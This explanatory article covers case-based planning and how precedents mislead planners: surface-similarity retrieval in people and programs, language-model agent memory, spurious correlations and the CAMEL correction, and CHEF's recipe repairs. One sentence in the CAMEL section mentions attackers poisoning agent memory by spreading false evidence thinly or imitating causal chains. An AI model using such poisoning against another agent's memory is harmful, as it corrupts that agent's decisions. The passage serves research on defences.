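# How Reusing Precedents Can Mislead Autonomous Planners in Novel Situations

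## How planners reuse earlier solutions

In case-based planning, an artificial intelligence program stores earlier problems together with the plans that solved them. Given a new problem, it finds a similar old one, changes the old plan to fit, and acts on the result. Each stored record is a *precedent* or *case*, and the store is the *case base* or *memory*. The alternative is *from-scratch planning*, in which the program builds every plan from the available actions without consulting precedents.

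*Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) traces the method to Roger Schank's theory of how one episode reminds people of another, which Schank's group at Yale turned into working programs in the early 1980s. The first case-based planner, CHEF, made new Szechwan recipes out of old ones, and *Case-based planning* (Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann, 2006) traces many later lines of work back to it. The idea has since returned in language-model agents. In these programs, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, reads a description of its situation, writes an action, reads the result, and repeats these steps until the task ends. Many such agents now keep records of finished tasks and read them before starting new ones.

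In both traditions, a precedent records what worked in the circumstances at the time. Whether it is still a good guide later depends on what has changed, and the planner may have no way to tell.

### A planning problem

Researchers usually write a planning problem as a triple ⟨I, G, A⟩, where I describes the initial state, G the goal, and A the set of available actions. The notation goes back to Fikes and Nilsson's *STRIPS* (1971), a problem solver that searched for a sequence of operators to turn an initial model of the world into one where the goal holds. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be carried out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The parcel delivery problem below, a common toy example, is simplified from the version in Ihrig and Kambhampati's *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures*.

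| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load parcel at X | parcel at X; plane at X | parcel in plane | parcel at X |
| Fly from X to Y | plane at X; Y is an airport | plane at Y | plane at X |
| Unload parcel at X | parcel in plane; plane at X | parcel at X | parcel in plane |

Suppose the plane starts at airport A, the parcel is at airport B, and the goal is to have the parcel at airport C. Four steps achieve the goal: fly from A to B, load the parcel, fly from B to C, and unload it. Without the first flight, the plan fails immediately, because loading requires the plane and the parcel to be in the same place. A sequence of actions is a solution if each action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the goal holds at the end. A program can check this very quickly by going through the actions in order and updating the facts after each one.

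Finding the sequence of actions takes the most computation. If ten actions are possible at every point, there are 10,000 sequences of four steps and a trillion of twelve. Practical planners search far more efficiently than by trying every sequence, but Hanks and Weld's *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* still gives exponential growth with the size of the problem as a reason for reusing old plans.

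### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

Case-based planning is a form of case-based reasoning, which Aamodt and Plaza divided into a cycle of four steps. Their names for the steps are still used. Suppose the case base contains the parcel plan above, and a new order is to move the parcel from airport D to C. *Retrieving* means describing the order in terms that the program can match against the case base (one parcel, one plane, destination C) and picking the most similar case. *Reusing* means adapting the old solution, here by replacing B with D throughout the plan. *Revising* means testing the proposed plan and repairing it if it fails. *Retaining* means storing whatever seems useful and labeling it so that a later search can find it. The program can also store failures as warnings.

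Revising is a limited safeguard. Aamodt and Plaza list three ways to test a plan: carry it out in the real world, ask a teacher, or run it in a simulation. Only the last two can catch a mistake before it does any damage. Real-world testing may also be slow. The outcome of a medical treatment can take months to appear, and a case made available in the meantime has to be marked as unevaluated.

Researchers reused earlier solutions to reduce search and to plan where no full model existed. CASEY, a program that diagnosed heart disease, had a causal model that could produce a diagnosis on its own, but slowly, so it reused old diagnoses where it could and used the model when they failed. Lockheed in Palo Alto had to decide which aircraft parts to heat together in a large oven, a job for which there was no theory and which only a few experienced people could do well. From 1990 it regularly used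 a case base of earlier loads to make these decisions. Muñoz-Avila and Cox, in *Case-Based Plan Adaptation*, describe cases as advice about where to search when the planner has a complete model, and as its knowledge of the domain when it doesn't.

Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, writes that case-based reasoning assumes similar problems have similar solutions and the kinds of problem a program meets tend to recur. Leake also notes a difficulty with planning without a model. Adapting an old solution properly takes knowledge of how the domain works, and people often turned to cases because they lacked that knowledge. Many systems of the time avoided this problem by dropping adaptation altogether. The program proposed an old case, and a person decided what to do with it.

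### Editing a plan and replaying its derivation

A planner that adapts an old plan itself can edit the plan directly, which is called *transformational reuse*. Alternatively, it can go back over the decisions that produced the plan and repeat those that still apply, which is called *derivational reuse* or *derivational replay*.

CHEF reused earlier recipes by editing them. Muñoz-Avila and Cox give the example of adapting a strawberry soufflé recipe for a kitchen without strawberries. A rule lists raspberries as a good substitute, so the program swaps the fruit to produce a raspberry soufflé recipe. It does not consider how the original recipe was derived. If the strawberries were chosen for a property that raspberries lack, the program could not detect the problem from the rule alone.

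Replay needs a fuller record that includes the decisions made in building the earlier plan. In Muñoz-Avila and Cox's example, the stored trace for a flight from Boston to San Francisco runs roughly as follows: add an action that flies the plane, add one that boards the passenger, add one that lets the passenger off, put boarding before flying, and put flying before getting off. The record may also include failed attempts, such as trying to board the plane at a subway station, and the reasons they failed. On a new problem, the planner goes through these decisions in order and checks whether each one's condition holds. In Ihrig and Kambhampati's planner, a decision to add a step for a subgoal applies only if that subgoal is still open in the new plan, and a decision to reorder steps to prevent a clash applies only if the new plan has that clash. The planner skips decisions whose conditions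 fail, then plans from scratch for whatever remains unsolved.

Replay therefore checks whether each earlier decision is still relevant. To do this, it needs a saved trace of those decisions, and generating a trace automatically requires a model of the domain. Where only finished plans survive, editing is the better choice. Editing can also be more careful than in the soufflé example. Hanks and Weld's planner, SPA, edits plans, but it records why each step and each ordering is there, and it can withdraw any of them.

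### The same cycle in language-model agents

Language-model agents reuse earlier solutions by drawing on *trajectories*, the full records of their observations and actions on individual tasks. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write a trajectory as a sequence of observation-action pairs, ⟨(o₁, a₁), …, (o_T, a_T)⟩. Some agents store whole trajectories, while others condense them into insights, workflows or skills. An *insight* is a short rule or lesson drawn from one or more trajectories. *ExpeL* (2023) describes an agent that receives both insights and successful trajectories from similar tasks, all in ordinary language that a person can read, change or delete. A *workflow* is a routine that recurs across tasks. A *skill* is a procedure packaged for reuse, often as program code. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, gave agents workflows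 from earlier web tasks, and success rates rose by 24.6% and 51.1%, in relative terms, on two benchmarks.

Whatever its form, the memory typically reaches the agent as text in the prompt, the material that the model reads before it writes its next action. Luo and colleagues express the arrangement as a probability distribution:

next action ~ π(action | instructions, current observation, retrieved memory)

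The formula treats a retrieved memory the same way as the agent's current observations and does not test whether the memory comes from a similar situation. Luo and colleagues also report that agents have a marked tendency to follow trajectories that once succeeded, a form of *experience following*.

Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, map the four-step cycle onto such agents. The mapping works well for retrieval, where a program turns the new task and each stored one into a long list of numbers, an *embedding*, and fetches the cases whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The mapping is much looser for reuse. Hatalis and colleagues describe adaptation as selecting parts of the old solutions, transforming them and composing the result, but the language model does all of this while writing its answer. Unlike replay, this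 process has no list of decisions with conditions attached, so there is no obvious place for another program to reject a decision.

Usually nothing else checks whether an earlier solution fits the new situation before the agent acts. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories of earlier work on the same software project. The memories helped with some tasks but made agents fail others they could otherwise solve, mainly because the agents reused a memory without reassessing whether it applied.

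The agents also differ from case-based planners in that much of what they gain from memory has little to do with any precedent's solution. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined coding tasks that an agent failed without memory but solved with insights transferred from elsewhere, and used a language model to sort the reasons. Specific algorithmic strategies accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. Most of the benefit came from general working habits, such as keeping edits small and writing one's own tests when official ones are missing. Such habits should survive a change of circumstances better than a borrowed plan would.

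Much of the evidence on agent memory comes from a few test environments. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks in a simulated world by typing one command at a time. ScienceWorld uses the same format for science experiments. WebArena tests whether an agent can complete tasks on websites. In AppWorld, an agent does everyday tasks through apps' programming interfaces, and one of the test sets requires apps the agent has not seen before.

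### What can be new about a situation

A planning problem can be novel in its goals, starting conditions, available actions or causal rules. The goals differ if the order now includes a second parcel. The starting conditions differ if the plane is at another airport. The available actions differ if the airline has withdrawn the plane and there are only trucks. The causal rules differ if an action with the same name no longer has the same effect. For example, if airport C has begun to hold incoming parcels in customs, unloading a parcel there now puts it in a warehouse instead of at its destination.

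Classical work dealt mainly with changes in goals and starting conditions. Ihrig and Kambhampati attribute misleading cases to extra goals and changed initial conditions, and Hanks and Weld assume a fixed set of actions. These changes are easier to deal with because goals and starting conditions are in the problem statement, where a planner can compare them with the precedent's, though it may not know which differences matter. A changed causal rule appears there only if someone has updated the action descriptions. Luo and colleagues similarly point out that agents' outdated knowledge often fails without any overt sign and can still look highly relevant to the task.

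### Lost time and wrong action

How much damage a bad precedent does depends largely on whether the planner verifies its plans. Hanks and Weld proved that, whatever precedent it starts from, SPA is *sound*, meaning that any plan it returns achieves the goal, and *complete*, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists. A bad precedent only slows SPA down, because it has to take the precedent apart, and this may take longer than planning from scratch. The same is true of Ihrig and Kambhampati's planner, DERSNLP+EBL. They use *mis-retrieval* to mean that the planner retrieves a precedent whose guidance it cannot extend to a solution of the new problem, so it has to back out and search again.

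CHEF had no such guarantee. Its knowledge could be incomplete or inconsistent, and Cox and colleagues note that a system like it can generate a plan that fails when executed. A language-model agent that acts on a remembered routine without checking it runs the same risk. A bad precedent can then lead it to take a wrong action, which may be hard to undo.

The two harms are less distinct than they seem. A proof of soundness holds only relative to the action descriptions. If SPA had planned the delivery to airport C with the old description of unloading, the plan would have passed verification, but the parcel would still be in customs. Verification catches precedents that conflict with the planner's model of the world, but it doesn't help when the model is as out of date as the precedent.

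### Measuring the harm

*Negative transfer* means doing worse on a new task because of earlier experience. The overall success rate can hide it, since a memory that fixes ten tasks and spoils ten others leaves the rate unchanged. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures gains and losses separately. The agent first runs each task three times without memory, and the majority result is B, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then runs each task three times with memory, and each of these runs gives its own M, also 1 or 0.

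Gain = Pr(M = 1 | B = 0)

Regression = Pr(M = 0 | B = 1)

*Gain* is how often the agent succeeds with memory on tasks that it mostly fails without memory. *Regression* is how often it fails with memory on tasks that it mostly solves without memory. Chen and colleagues report the corresponding quantities as Rescue and Harm.

If p is the share of tasks with B = 1, the success rate with memory is p × (1 − Regression) + (1 − p) × Gain. The better an agent is to begin with, the less regression it takes to cancel a given gain. When p is 90%, for example, a regression of 5% cancels a gain of 45%, because the agent loses 4.5 tasks and wins 4.5 in every hundred.

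Regression figures are also hard to interpret unless the agent is rerun without memory for comparison. Language-model agents can behave differently from one run to the next, so some successes turn into failures by chance. When Lee and colleagues reran their agent without memory and scored it against the same majority results, they measured a "regression" of 9.7%. A 9% regression for an agent with memory in that setting would therefore not have shown that memory was doing net harm to tasks the agent could already solve.

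## Why retrieval favours cases that look alike

A misleading precedent does harm only if the planner retrieves it, and planners generally retrieve the case that seems most similar to the new problem. *Surface similarity* is likeness in objects, words or setting, while *structural similarity* is likeness in the relations, especially causal ones, that determine whether a solution carries over. Suppose a planner that has stored the parcel plan must take a passenger from one island to another by ferry. The new problem has no plane, parcel or airport, but the old plan's structure fits: bring the vehicle to the passenger, board, travel, get off. An order to fly a parcel to an airport that has just closed looks much more like the old problem, but the old plan would not work.

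Psychologists have measured how much each kind of similarity contributes to retrieval in people. One model from this work begins with nearly the same calculation that many language-model agents use to search their memories, so the human results are relevant to those agents too.

### The fortress and the tumor

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumor with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that their combined strength is high enough only where they meet. In a control group of 50 students, 8% thought of this solution.

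Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines under the roads will go off if a large force passes, but small groups can cross safely. The general splits the army and sends a group down each road so they arrive together. The story has much the same structure as the tumor problem but shares almost none of its surface details.

In one experiment, 27 students memorized the fortress story along with two unrelated stories and then tried the tumor problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 who got no hint, only 3 (20%) did. Two of those 3 gave incomplete versions and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student made the connection. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, with average recall of 32 and 34 of its 43 points. Most of the students without a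 hint remembered a precedent they could have used, but the tumor problem didn't bring it to mind.

Novick and Holyoak (1991), in *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, explain that the comparison isolates retrieval because the hint removes that step but leaves the rest of the task unchanged. Any improvement therefore shows how hard retrieval was. The groups were small, but the effect is robust. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, report that in Gick and Holyoak's 1980 and 1983 experiments, about 10% of people solved the tumor problem with no story, 30% with the story, and 75% with the story and a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, replicated the benefit of the hint.

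Structure mattered much more once people were using a story. Gick and Holyoak wrote a version in which the general again sends small groups down many roads, but this time to stage a parade that the whole country can see. The solution reads almost the same, though the problem is different. All the students were given a hint, and 76% found the ray solution after the attack story, compared with 49% after the parade story.

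The same experiments contain an early example of a precedent leading people to a bad solution. Forty-five students tried to solve the fortress problem before moving on to the tumor problem. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another, 10 (42%) later suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21 (14%). Spreading the rays over time doesn't work, because the healthy tissue still receives as much radiation as the tumor. The instructions asked for every idea, including rejected ones, so some of the 10 may have seen the flaw.

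Even a good precedent narrowed the search. Students who had read the attack story proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 for students without a story. After reading the attack story, 2% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those without a story. This narrowing does little harm when the precedent fits, but when it doesn't, the planner may have lost the alternatives without gaining anything.

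### Easily recalled, poorly matched

The fortress experiments used very few stories and didn't vary surface and structural similarity independently. Gentner and colleagues addressed both limitations. In their second experiment, 36 students read 20 short stories and 12 fillers. A week later they read 20 new stories, each related to one of the originals, and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind.

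In one original story, a hunter shoots at Karla, a hawk, and misses because his arrows have no feathers. She gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. A new story with the same structure features two countries. One attacks its neighbor with badly aimed missiles, the neighbor gives it the computers it needs, and it promises not to attack again. In the surface match, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise of safety, but he later shoots the eagle with an arrow that carries them. Anyone who took Karla's story as a precedent for the eagle's would wrongly expect the sportsman to keep his promise.

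Separate groups of students rated how *sound* each pairing was, meaning how well a person could predict one story from the other. All the pairs shared individual events, such as an attack or a gift.

| What else the stories shared | Original recalled | Soundness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and causal plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| Characters only | 53% | 2.70 |
| Causal plot only | 12% | 4.16 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.58 |

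Shared characters raised recall by more than 40 percentage points, while a shared plot made no significant difference. The pattern was reversed for soundness. Across the 80 pairings, the correlation between a match's soundness and how often people recalled it was 0.008. In the first experiment, the same students did both tasks and rated as unsound the kind of match they had recalled most easily, so the difference was not simply due to the raters being better judges.

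A third experiment removed shared events from some of the surface matches, so that only the kinds of characters and objects were alike. These matches still brought back the original story 17% of the time, against 7% for purely structural matches. A fourth experiment tested whether people had failed to take in the plots properly. Students given a choice between possible matches could tell them apart by structure, so the information was in memory but did little to bring a story back.

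The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In the first experiment, purely structural matches did much better, at 44%, though surface matches still led with 78%. In 1987, Holyoak and Koh found that surface and structural similarity contributed about equally to spontaneous retrieval of a story relevant to the tumor problem. Gentner and colleagues reply that people solving problems may discard useless memories before reporting them, which would make retrieval look more sensitive to structure than it is.

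Recalling the wrong story can make people worse at solving problems, as Brian Ross showed in 1984. He taught people six principles of probability, each through a different story, such as one about a drunk and his keys. A familiar story line in a test problem helped if it had been taught with the principle the problem needed, but if it had been taught with another principle, people did worse than they did with an unfamiliar story line. In her 1988 experiments, Laura Novick gave mathematical novices and experts a set of earlier problems, including some that looked like the new problem and some that shared its structure. Both groups often began by retrieving a look-alike, and the novices were slower to give it up.

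### Aligning two situations

In Gentner's *structure-mapping theory*, a sound analogy matches the relations in one situation with those in another, whatever the attributes of the objects involved. Attributes are properties such as being a hawk or being red, and relations hold between things, as when one attacks another. A higher-order relation connects other relations, as causing connects giving and promising in "the gift caused the promise."

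In the theory, each item in one situation can correspond to at most one in the other, and if two relations correspond, the things they relate must correspond too. Under a third principle, *systematicity*, a connected system of relations is a better match than the same number of isolated facts.

*MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) illustrates analogy with Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. The nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets, because in both cases a light body revolves around a heavy one that attracts it. The sun is also hotter than the planets and a different color, but the analogy leaves those facts out because they play no part in the causal system. Once the two systems are matched, anything in the solar system's causal structure that is missing from the atom becomes a *candidate inference*, a guess about the atom that still needs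 checking. One such guess is that gravity holds the electrons, which is wrong. Even a structurally sound precedent can therefore mislead a planner that treats candidate inferences as facts.

A program called the Structure-Mapping Engine, or SME, carries out the comparison in four steps:

1. It pairs up statements that use the same relation or attribute, and then the things those statements are about.
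2. It combines these pairs into larger interpretations that obey the limits above. Most of the initial pairs conflict with one another, so no single interpretation can contain them all.
3. It scores each interpretation. Every pair passes part of its score down to the pairs beneath it, which gives deep, connected structures an advantage over scattered matches.
4. It lists the candidate inferences.

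The first step of a comparison alone takes time proportional to the square of the number of items in a description. That is manageable for one comparison, but Forbus and colleagues considered it implausible that a mind could do this for every item in a large memory each time it is reminded of something.

### A cheap filter before the comparison

Their solution, MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), was to run SME on only a few candidates. MAC filters the whole memory down to a handful of items, and FAC then uses SME to compare each of them with the new situation.

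MAC compares situations using *content vectors*, which are lists of how often each relation, attribute or other term in the program's vocabulary occurs in a description. If a story contains four statements of the form "A implies B," the entry for "implies" is 4. MAC scales every vector to length one, then calculates the *dot product* of the new situation's vector and each stored vector by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The dot product roughly estimates how many pairs SME would find, but it tends to be too high because it doesn't account for whether those pairs could belong to the same consistent match. MAC keeps the item with the highest score and any others within 10% of it.

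An invented example shows how the filter can lose the case that a planner needs. A robot tries to move a crate across a bridge and fails because the crate exceeds the bridge's weight limit. Memory holds two cases. In one, the robot couldn't move a crate across a bridge because the bridge was locked, so it fetched a key. In the other, a computer couldn't move a file through a mail server because the file exceeded the server's size limit, so it sent the file in parts.

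| Terms in the description | New problem | Locked bridge | Oversized file |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot, crate, bridge | 1 each | 1 each | 0 |
| computer, file, server | 0 | 0 | 1 each |
| moves, fails, causes | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| exceeds limit of | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| locked | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each description contains seven terms, so each vector has length √7 before scaling. The new problem shares six terms with the locked bridge, for a score of 6/7, or 0.86. It shares four with the oversized file, for a score of 4/7, or 0.57. The cut-off is 90% of the best score, about 0.77, so MAC discards the oversized-file case.

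Comparing the relations gives the opposite ranking. In both the new problem and the file case, exceeding a limit causes a move to fail, so all four relations match. The locked-bridge case matches only in that a move failed, because the cause of that failure has no counterpart in the new problem. If the planner had received the file case, it could have inferred that the crate's contents should go across in several trips. Given the locked-bridge case instead, it looks for a key and may then drive an overweight load onto the bridge.

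FAC can't correct this, because it never receives the file case. Forbus and colleagues built FAC without a minimum score, so it would return the locked bridge as the best match available. Raising the required similarity wouldn't help here, since the useful case has the lower score.

The model's test runs show the same limitation. Forbus and colleagues coded nine sets of the hawk-type stories by hand, put 36 stories in memory and probed it with the nine originals. MAC passed 3.4 stories per probe to FAC, which kept 1.6. FAC rejected most stories from unrelated sets, reducing them from 1.33 per probe to 0.22. Yet the final output contained twice as many surface matches as purely structural ones, 0.44 against 0.22 per probe. SME normally scores structural matches higher, but MAC seldom sent it both kinds at once.

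These runs reproduced the order in which people recall the different kinds of match. They don't prove that human memory works this way, and 36 hand-coded stories are a very small memory. Still, the model provides a possible explanation that doesn't depend on anything peculiar to people. Careful comparison takes a lot of computation, so a large memory needs a quick search first, and quick searches are poor at detecting structure. A planner with only forty cases could skip the quick search and run a structural comparison on all of them.

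Designers of case-based planners can also avoid the problem by labeling cases with their goals and causal patterns, or by ranking them by how easily the planner could adapt them, a method called adaptation-guided retrieval. To label a case this way, a person or program must work out the relevant structure when storing it. Forbus and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for a large collection.

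### How embeddings compare

Many language-model agents search their memories by *cosine similarity*. If q is the embedding of the new task and m the embedding of a stored one, the score is

similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The fraction divides the dot product of the two vectors by the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. MAC scales its vectors to length one beforehand, so its dot product is also a cosine.

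Each entry in a content vector counts a particular term, whereas the entries in an embedding come from a neural network trained on text and usually can't be interpreted so simply. Embeddings can therefore reflect that "crate" and "box" are close in meaning, which content vectors can't do unless someone has coded both words with the same term. Embeddings may also capture some of the relations a text describes. A real embedding model might rate the oversized file higher than the invented calculation did.

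Both methods reduce each comparison to a single number. That number doesn't show that the crate corresponds to the file or that the two failures had the same cause. Content vectors discard roles entirely, so "the truck waits for the plane" and "the plane waits for the truck" produce identical vectors because they contain the same terms. Embeddings can reflect word order, but a high cosine similarity still doesn't show which roles matched.

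An agent's language model could in principle do what FAC does by comparing the retrieved records with the current task before using them. The usual setup doesn't require this comparison, and Chen and colleagues found that coding agents often reused memories without reassessing them. Even if the model did make the comparison, it could consider only the records the search had returned.

### Spurious correlations in agent memory

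Retrieval by resemblance can also return a record that seems relevant only because it and the current task are both connected to something else. In *The Trap of Trajectory*, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents act on such *spurious correlations*, associations that don't reflect a causal link. They distinguish three ways these correlations can arise.

In *explicit confounding*, a recorded third factor influences both what the agent retrieves and what it should do. In the household simulation ALFWorld, for example, when the task is to heat something and put it somewhere, the task type leads the agent to retrieve old trajectories that mention a microwave and also makes going to the microwave the right action. The agent can learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved memory mentions one. This shortcut works as long as such memories appear only during heating tasks.

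*Unmeasured confounding* has the same form, but the common factor is missing from the records. For example, a user's unstated preference might have shaped both the stored conversations and the answers that satisfied the user.

The remaining type, *collider bias*, comes from selecting which cases to store. Suppose a delivery succeeds if the agent checked the route or the road was clear, and the agent stores only successes. Every stored delivery without a check then had a clear road, so skipping the check appears to go with clear roads, even though the two are unrelated across all deliveries.

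Tang and colleagues built test queries to trigger each type, using ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, a set of long conversations and a simulated online shop. They tested four memory systems. A-Mem and Mem0 search by vector similarity, while G-Memory and AriGraph store records as a network and follow the links between them. The results below are for ALFWorld with the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The last three columns show how often the agent's reasoning relied on the spurious pattern.

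| Memory | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Explicit confounding | Unmeasured confounding | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system improved the agent's ordinary performance but also made it much more likely to act on a spurious pattern. AriGraph was the most accurate and also acted on spurious patterns most often. Tang and colleagues explain that useful and spurious records reach the agent through the same matching process, so a system that is better at finding one is also better at finding the other. Storing memories as a network didn't help, because the links also reflect association. The queries were designed to trigger these errors, so the results don't measure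 how often agents act on such patterns in ordinary use.

The researchers also propose a correction called CAMEL, which adjusts the embeddings both when the agent stores a record and when it searches, without extra calls to the language model.

CAMEL treats whatever the records from one step have in common as context and subtracts it before storing them. A step is one interaction with memory, for example while the agent stands at the kitchen counter holding a tomato. For a new record with embedding h, CAMEL stores h − μ, where μ is the average embedding for that step so far. It also selects which records to keep by how much they differ from existing ones, regardless of whether the run succeeded, which is meant to prevent collider bias.

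During a search, CAMEL looks for directions in the embedding space along which records differ more between steps than within them, and treats these as non-causal. For each retrieved record, it measures how far the record extends along each such direction and takes the median:

σ(m) = median of |vₗ · m̃| over the non-causal directions vₗ

Here m̃ is the record's embedding after the correction in storage. A record with a large σ probably ranked highly because of shared context, so CAMEL moves it down the list.

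With G-Memory on ALFWorld and Llama 4 as the language model, CAMEL lowered the rate for explicit confounding from 41.9% to 22.9%, for unmeasured confounding from 57.6% to 38.3%, and for collider bias from 34.2% to 15.8%. It also raised accuracy on ordinary tasks from 83.4% to 91.0%. The older methods that Tang and colleagues tried often improved either these rates or accuracy but worsened the other.

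Much of the spurious reliance remained, however. In ScienceWorld with AriGraph, the rate for unmeasured confounding was still 58.0% after the correction. Attackers who knew how CAMEL works could also weaken it by spreading false evidence thinly over many steps or by imitating a real causal chain in the network, though accuracy stayed above that of an agent with no memory.

CAMEL also relies on the assumption that whatever a step's records share is causally unimportant, but context sometimes decides whether an action will work. In the reordering, σ depends only on the record, not on the current task. The reordering covers only records that the search returned, so it can move a misleading record down the list but can't recover a useful one that the search missed. The correction in storage might recover such records by changing the similarity scores, but it doesn't compare the structure of the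 current task with that of the recorded one.

### When appearances are a good guide

Retrieving cases by appearance is a reasonable strategy because things that look alike often work alike. Forbus and colleagues point out that a new bicycle reminds people of other bicycles, and that riding it is like riding them. In the hawk experiments, people most often recalled stories that matched in both characters and plot, and in Ross's experiment a familiar story line helped when it went with the right principle.

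This is a good defense of retrieval that takes little computation in a stable setting, but it is weaker for novel situations, where familiar objects may no longer behave as they did. The case base can't be used to estimate how often that will happen, because its cases predate the change.

People can also do better than the early experiments suggest. Novick and Holyoak report that students with higher scores on a standard mathematics test were more likely to apply an earlier problem's solution without a hint, partly because they were better at retrieving it. Chi and VanLehn (2012) argue in *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features* that experts perceive structure by noticing how surface features interact. In the bridge example, the crate's weight and the bridge's limit are both in the description, and the difficulty is seeing how they combine.

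How people study earlier cases also affects whether they retrieve them later. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found that people who had compared several stories with the same structure could later use that structure without a hint. The comparison presumably gave them an idea that depended less on any one setting. An agent might benefit in the same way from drawing insights from several trajectories, provided the trajectories differ enough on the surface.

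Timing may also matter, although the evidence conflicts. Gick and Holyoak let some students start on the tumor problem before reading the fortress story, but these students were no more likely to use the story. Christensen and Schunn (2005) tested a range of insight problems and found that people who had left a problem unsolved did use related material they came across afterwards, without anyone pointing it out.

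Kevin Dunbar and colleagues have argued that laboratory tasks underestimate people's ability to draw analogies more generally. When they asked people to come up with their own analogies, many shared the problem's structure and little else. This qualifies the claim that people retrieve by appearance, but it is less reassuring about planners. Their task is closer to the laboratory one because they have to find the right item in a fixed store that someone else, or an earlier run, has filled.

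Even the experts in Novick's experiments often first retrieved a problem that was only superficially similar. They did better than novices partly because they recognized the mistake sooner, which took knowledge of mathematics. A planner without a model of its domain has no comparable knowledge to help it reject a bad match.

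## Goals and conditions the precedent never faced

Even a precedent with the right structure can fail when the new problem adds a goal to the old one. The old plan may achieve the original goal in a way that blocks or spoils the new one, a conflict called a *goal interaction*. The precedent has no record of this conflict because the planner never had to achieve both goals at once. A change in the starting conditions can cause the same trouble.

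The planner can detect a goal that the precedent lacked but may not be able to determine whether it matters. Most extra goals are harmless, and a planner that rejected every precedent lacking one of its current goals would rarely reuse anything.

### A soggy stir-fry

Kristian Hammond's dissertation *Case-based Planning* (1986) describes several failures of this kind in CHEF, a recipe planner Hammond developed at Yale. In the main example, a user wants a stir-fried dish with beef and broccoli. CHEF searches for the stored recipe that meets as many of these goals as possible and finds beef with green beans, a stir-fry with a vegetable that broccoli can replace. It substitutes broccoli for the beans, then applies special rules for broccoli that add a step to chop it first and shorten the cooking time.

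The new recipe stir-fries the beef for a minute, adds the broccoli and cooks them together for three more minutes. It should give tender beef and crisp broccoli, but when CHEF runs the recipe in a simulator, the broccoli comes out soggy. The simulator is a set of rules about what each step does to each ingredient, and Hammond treats it as the program's equivalent of the real world.

CHEF had changed only one vegetable. Hammond deliberately kept such changes small because he thought that the less a program alters a successful plan, the less likely it is to break it. But the part of CHEF that edits recipes does no causal reasoning, so it can't detect when a small change upsets something the original recipe depended on. CHEF finds a new conflict only when it runs the recipe.

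CHEF explains the failure by working back through the simulator's record. The broccoli went soggy during the three-minute stir-fry because the pan held 4.8 teaspoons of liquid, which the beef released during the same step. CHEF then checks what a repair must preserve. It can remove the liquid, which serves no goal, but the recipe still needs the stir-frying to make the beef tender and the dish savory.

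CHEF stores its repair strategies under about twenty types of causal problem. Here, a side effect of one step spoils a condition that the same step needs, and CHEF has three strategies for that:

- replace the step with one that lacks the side effect;
- do something during the step that removes the side effect;
- split the step in two.

CHEF finds no way to make either of the first two repairs in this recipe, so it splits the step. The cook now stir-fries the broccoli alone for three minutes and takes it out, stir-fries the beef for three minutes, and then returns the broccoli for half a minute. If the liquid had served a goal, CHEF would have classified the problem differently and looked for repairs that kept the liquid.

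### Anticipating the next failure

If CHEF stored only the repaired recipe, it would repeat the mistake, so it also works out which features of the request predict the failure. Under its rules, any meat releases liquid when stir-fried, so it generalizes from beef to meat. Liquid also makes crisp vegetables soggy, so it generalizes from broccoli to crisp vegetables, but not to all vegetables. The resulting warning applies only when a request combines stir-frying, meat and a crisp vegetable. A second warning covers crisp vegetables stir-fried with liquid seasonings, since too much liquid from any source makes them soggy.

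CHEF stores the repaired recipe under the goals it meets and the problem it avoids. When a user later asks for a stir-fry with chicken and snow peas, the warning applies, so CHEF adds "avoid soggy vegetables" to its search goals. It retrieves the beef with broccoli recipe, even though another recipe in memory already contains chicken. It swaps in the new ingredients and keeps the separate cooking steps.

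This partly remedies retrieval by appearance. Without the warning, CHEF would have chosen the chicken recipe as the closer match and produced soggy snow peas. Hammond argues that no index of ingredients alone, however detailed, could have prevented this, because the best precedent shared fewer ingredients with the request.

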